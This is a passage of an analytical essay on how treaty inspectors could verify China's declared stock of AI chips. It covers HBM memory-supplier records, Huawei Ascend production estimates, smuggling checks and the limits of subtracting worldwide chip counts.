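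Perfect records of lawful imports would barely change the range. Full access to Chinese factories would hardly affect the maximum, but it would raise the minimum by about 170,000, enough to cast doubt on a declaration of 1.5 million that would otherwise pass.

Estimates of domestic output are uncertain partly because it is unclear how powerful the chips are, not just how many exist. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range of its estimate mainly to the conversion to H100-equivalents, especially for Huawei's chips. Inspectors could reduce that uncertainty by testing a few of Huawei's Ascend chips, or the treaty could assign each chip model a fixed rating.

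Memory suppliers' records would help check the number of chips, but mainly by setting a maximum. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei had made 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together provide 78 percent of the domestic computing power. If the suppliers confirmed that they had sold China 13 million HBM stacks, and Huawei got all of them and lost none in packaging, it could have made the 910Bs and 1.3 million 910Cs, twice ChinaTalk's figure for the 910C.

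If Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and lost a fifth of those in packaging, the maximum would fall to 740,000. Inspectors would need Huawei's purchasing and production records to confirm those percentages. Even then, some of the memory could still be in a warehouse, so the suppliers' records can't set a minimum.

Foreign memory records will also cover a shrinking share of new chips. Epoch AI forecasts that most of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 will come from chips without foreign HBM. In the same forecast, Huawei alone adds almost as much computing power that year as ChinaTalk estimates China had acquired from domestic makers before 2026. Inspectors will therefore need access to Chinese memory makers and packaging plants, and the further back their records go, the better. Access that starts with the treaty would cover only new chips, and a government could have altered the records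 of earlier production by then.

The best evidence about smuggling may come from outside China. If inspectors found Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs in Southeast Asia, analysts could remove from the estimate the largest disputed case after Supermicro. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several ways to check on exported chips, such as asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen ones, or measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers in known locations.

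Inspectors could also count the chips in every other country and subtract them from the world's total production to get a maximum for China's foreign-made chips. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which roughly 18 million are outside China. But if inspectors miscounted those 18 million by 5 percent, the error would be about 900,000, as large as the gap between the median and high estimates of smuggling.
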